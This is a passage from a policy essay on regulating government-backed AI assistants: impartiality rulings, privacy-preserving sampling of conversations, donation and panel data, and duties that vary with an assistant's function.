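Five days after the complaint, the regulator rules that the operator broke its duty of due impartiality and orders it to remove the instruction that day. The regulator publishes the ruling, the test questions and the ministry's request, but nothing about the care worker. Each user's app checks for a pension answer from the faulty version and, if it finds one, shows a correction with both sides' arguments. This check runs on the user's phone, so the operator never learns who received the correction. A broadcaster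 can only read out a correction, which may not reach everyone who saw the original programme.

If the assistant had dismissed the critics in only 3 of the 200 answers, and the government's case about as often, the regulator should have found no breach. Punishing every isolated lapse would lead operators to make their assistants refuse political questions. The care worker would still have been entitled to a corrected answer.

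### Checking conversations without exposing users

Complaints will miss most slanted answers, so the regulator also needs to look at conversations that nobody complained about. Ofcom has begun something similar with the BBC. Under a protocol published in July, Ofcom (2026) will randomly select a quarter of the complaints that reached the BBC's final stage but that complainants didn't take further, and report each year on whether the BBC's output met the standards.

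For an assistant, software could pick a small random share of conversations as they happen, remove the account details and put the remaining text in a store that only the regulator can open. That text may still identify the user. GOV.UK Chat rejects questions that contain patterns such as email addresses, telephone numbers and card numbers, but this check wouldn't catch a user's mention of being the only dentist on a small island. Reviewers should therefore work on the regulator's computers, see only the passages they need and delete them after a fixed period. The sponsoring ministry must have no access to the conversations. The regulator should publish totals, but none so small that a neighbour could guess who it describes.

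Some people won't want the state to sample their conversations even on these terms, and they should be able to opt out. The regulator could instead ask users to donate their receipts for political answers, after removing anything private. Donations are good for discovering unexpected faults, but angry or politically active people will donate more, so the regulator shouldn't use them to estimate how common a fault is. A better source for that estimate is a panel of a few thousand people, chosen to resemble the population, who agree to share their political conversations for several months. British television has long measured its audiences with a panel of households. Members of the regulator's panel might be more careful about what they ask because they know they are being watched, so the regulator should compare their results with the anonymous sample.

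### Duties that vary with function

Giving a benefits guide the full duties of a broadcaster would be excessive. The team behind GOV.UK Chat deliberately limited it to questions covered by government guidance. A guide like this doesn't need an editorial board or a panel of voters to rate its answers.

A public assistant needs a strict duty of accuracy. In the Open Data Institute's tests, one model wrongly said that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, a mistake that could cost the parent money. Another told a pregnant woman that she could claim a grant in Scotland that doesn't exist there. These models were not working from GOV.UK's pages alone, so their errors are not evidence about GOV.UK Chat. The errors still show how much harm an assistant can do on questions unrelated to politics. The duty should also cover people's rights against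 the government, because explaining a benefit without mentioning the right to appeal favours the department that pays it.

| Function | Accuracy | Impartiality | Operator and complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to official services | Full, including rights of appeal | No praise or criticism of any party | A department may run it, with an ombudsman for complaints |
| Agent that files applications | Full, and the user approves each form before it goes | The same as for a guide | The same, plus a record and a way to undo mistakes |
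| General chatbot | Full for factual claims | Full whenever people ask about politics | Arm's-length operator and independent regulator |
| News assistant | Full, with sources | Full in all news answers | Broadcaster's editors and the broadcasting regulator |

The duties should depend on what an assistant does, whatever its sponsor calls it. Otherwise a ministry could label a general chatbot a "guide" and avoid most of the duties. The regulator could check by asking a supposed guide a few hundred political questions. If it regularly answers them, the fuller duties should apply until the operator stops it from doing so.

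An operator might instead make a general chatbot refuse all political questions to qualify for the lighter duties. That should be acceptable for a homework helper or a translation tool, but not for the everyday assistant that a government offers to the whole population.

Subscriptions such as Malta's don't fit the table well, because the government can't give OpenAI's engineers a charter. It can still take on some duties as the buyer, such as publishing the contract, commissioning an audit in Maltese before paying, and letting people choose between two or more assistants. The audit would help people choose and help the government decide whether to renew.
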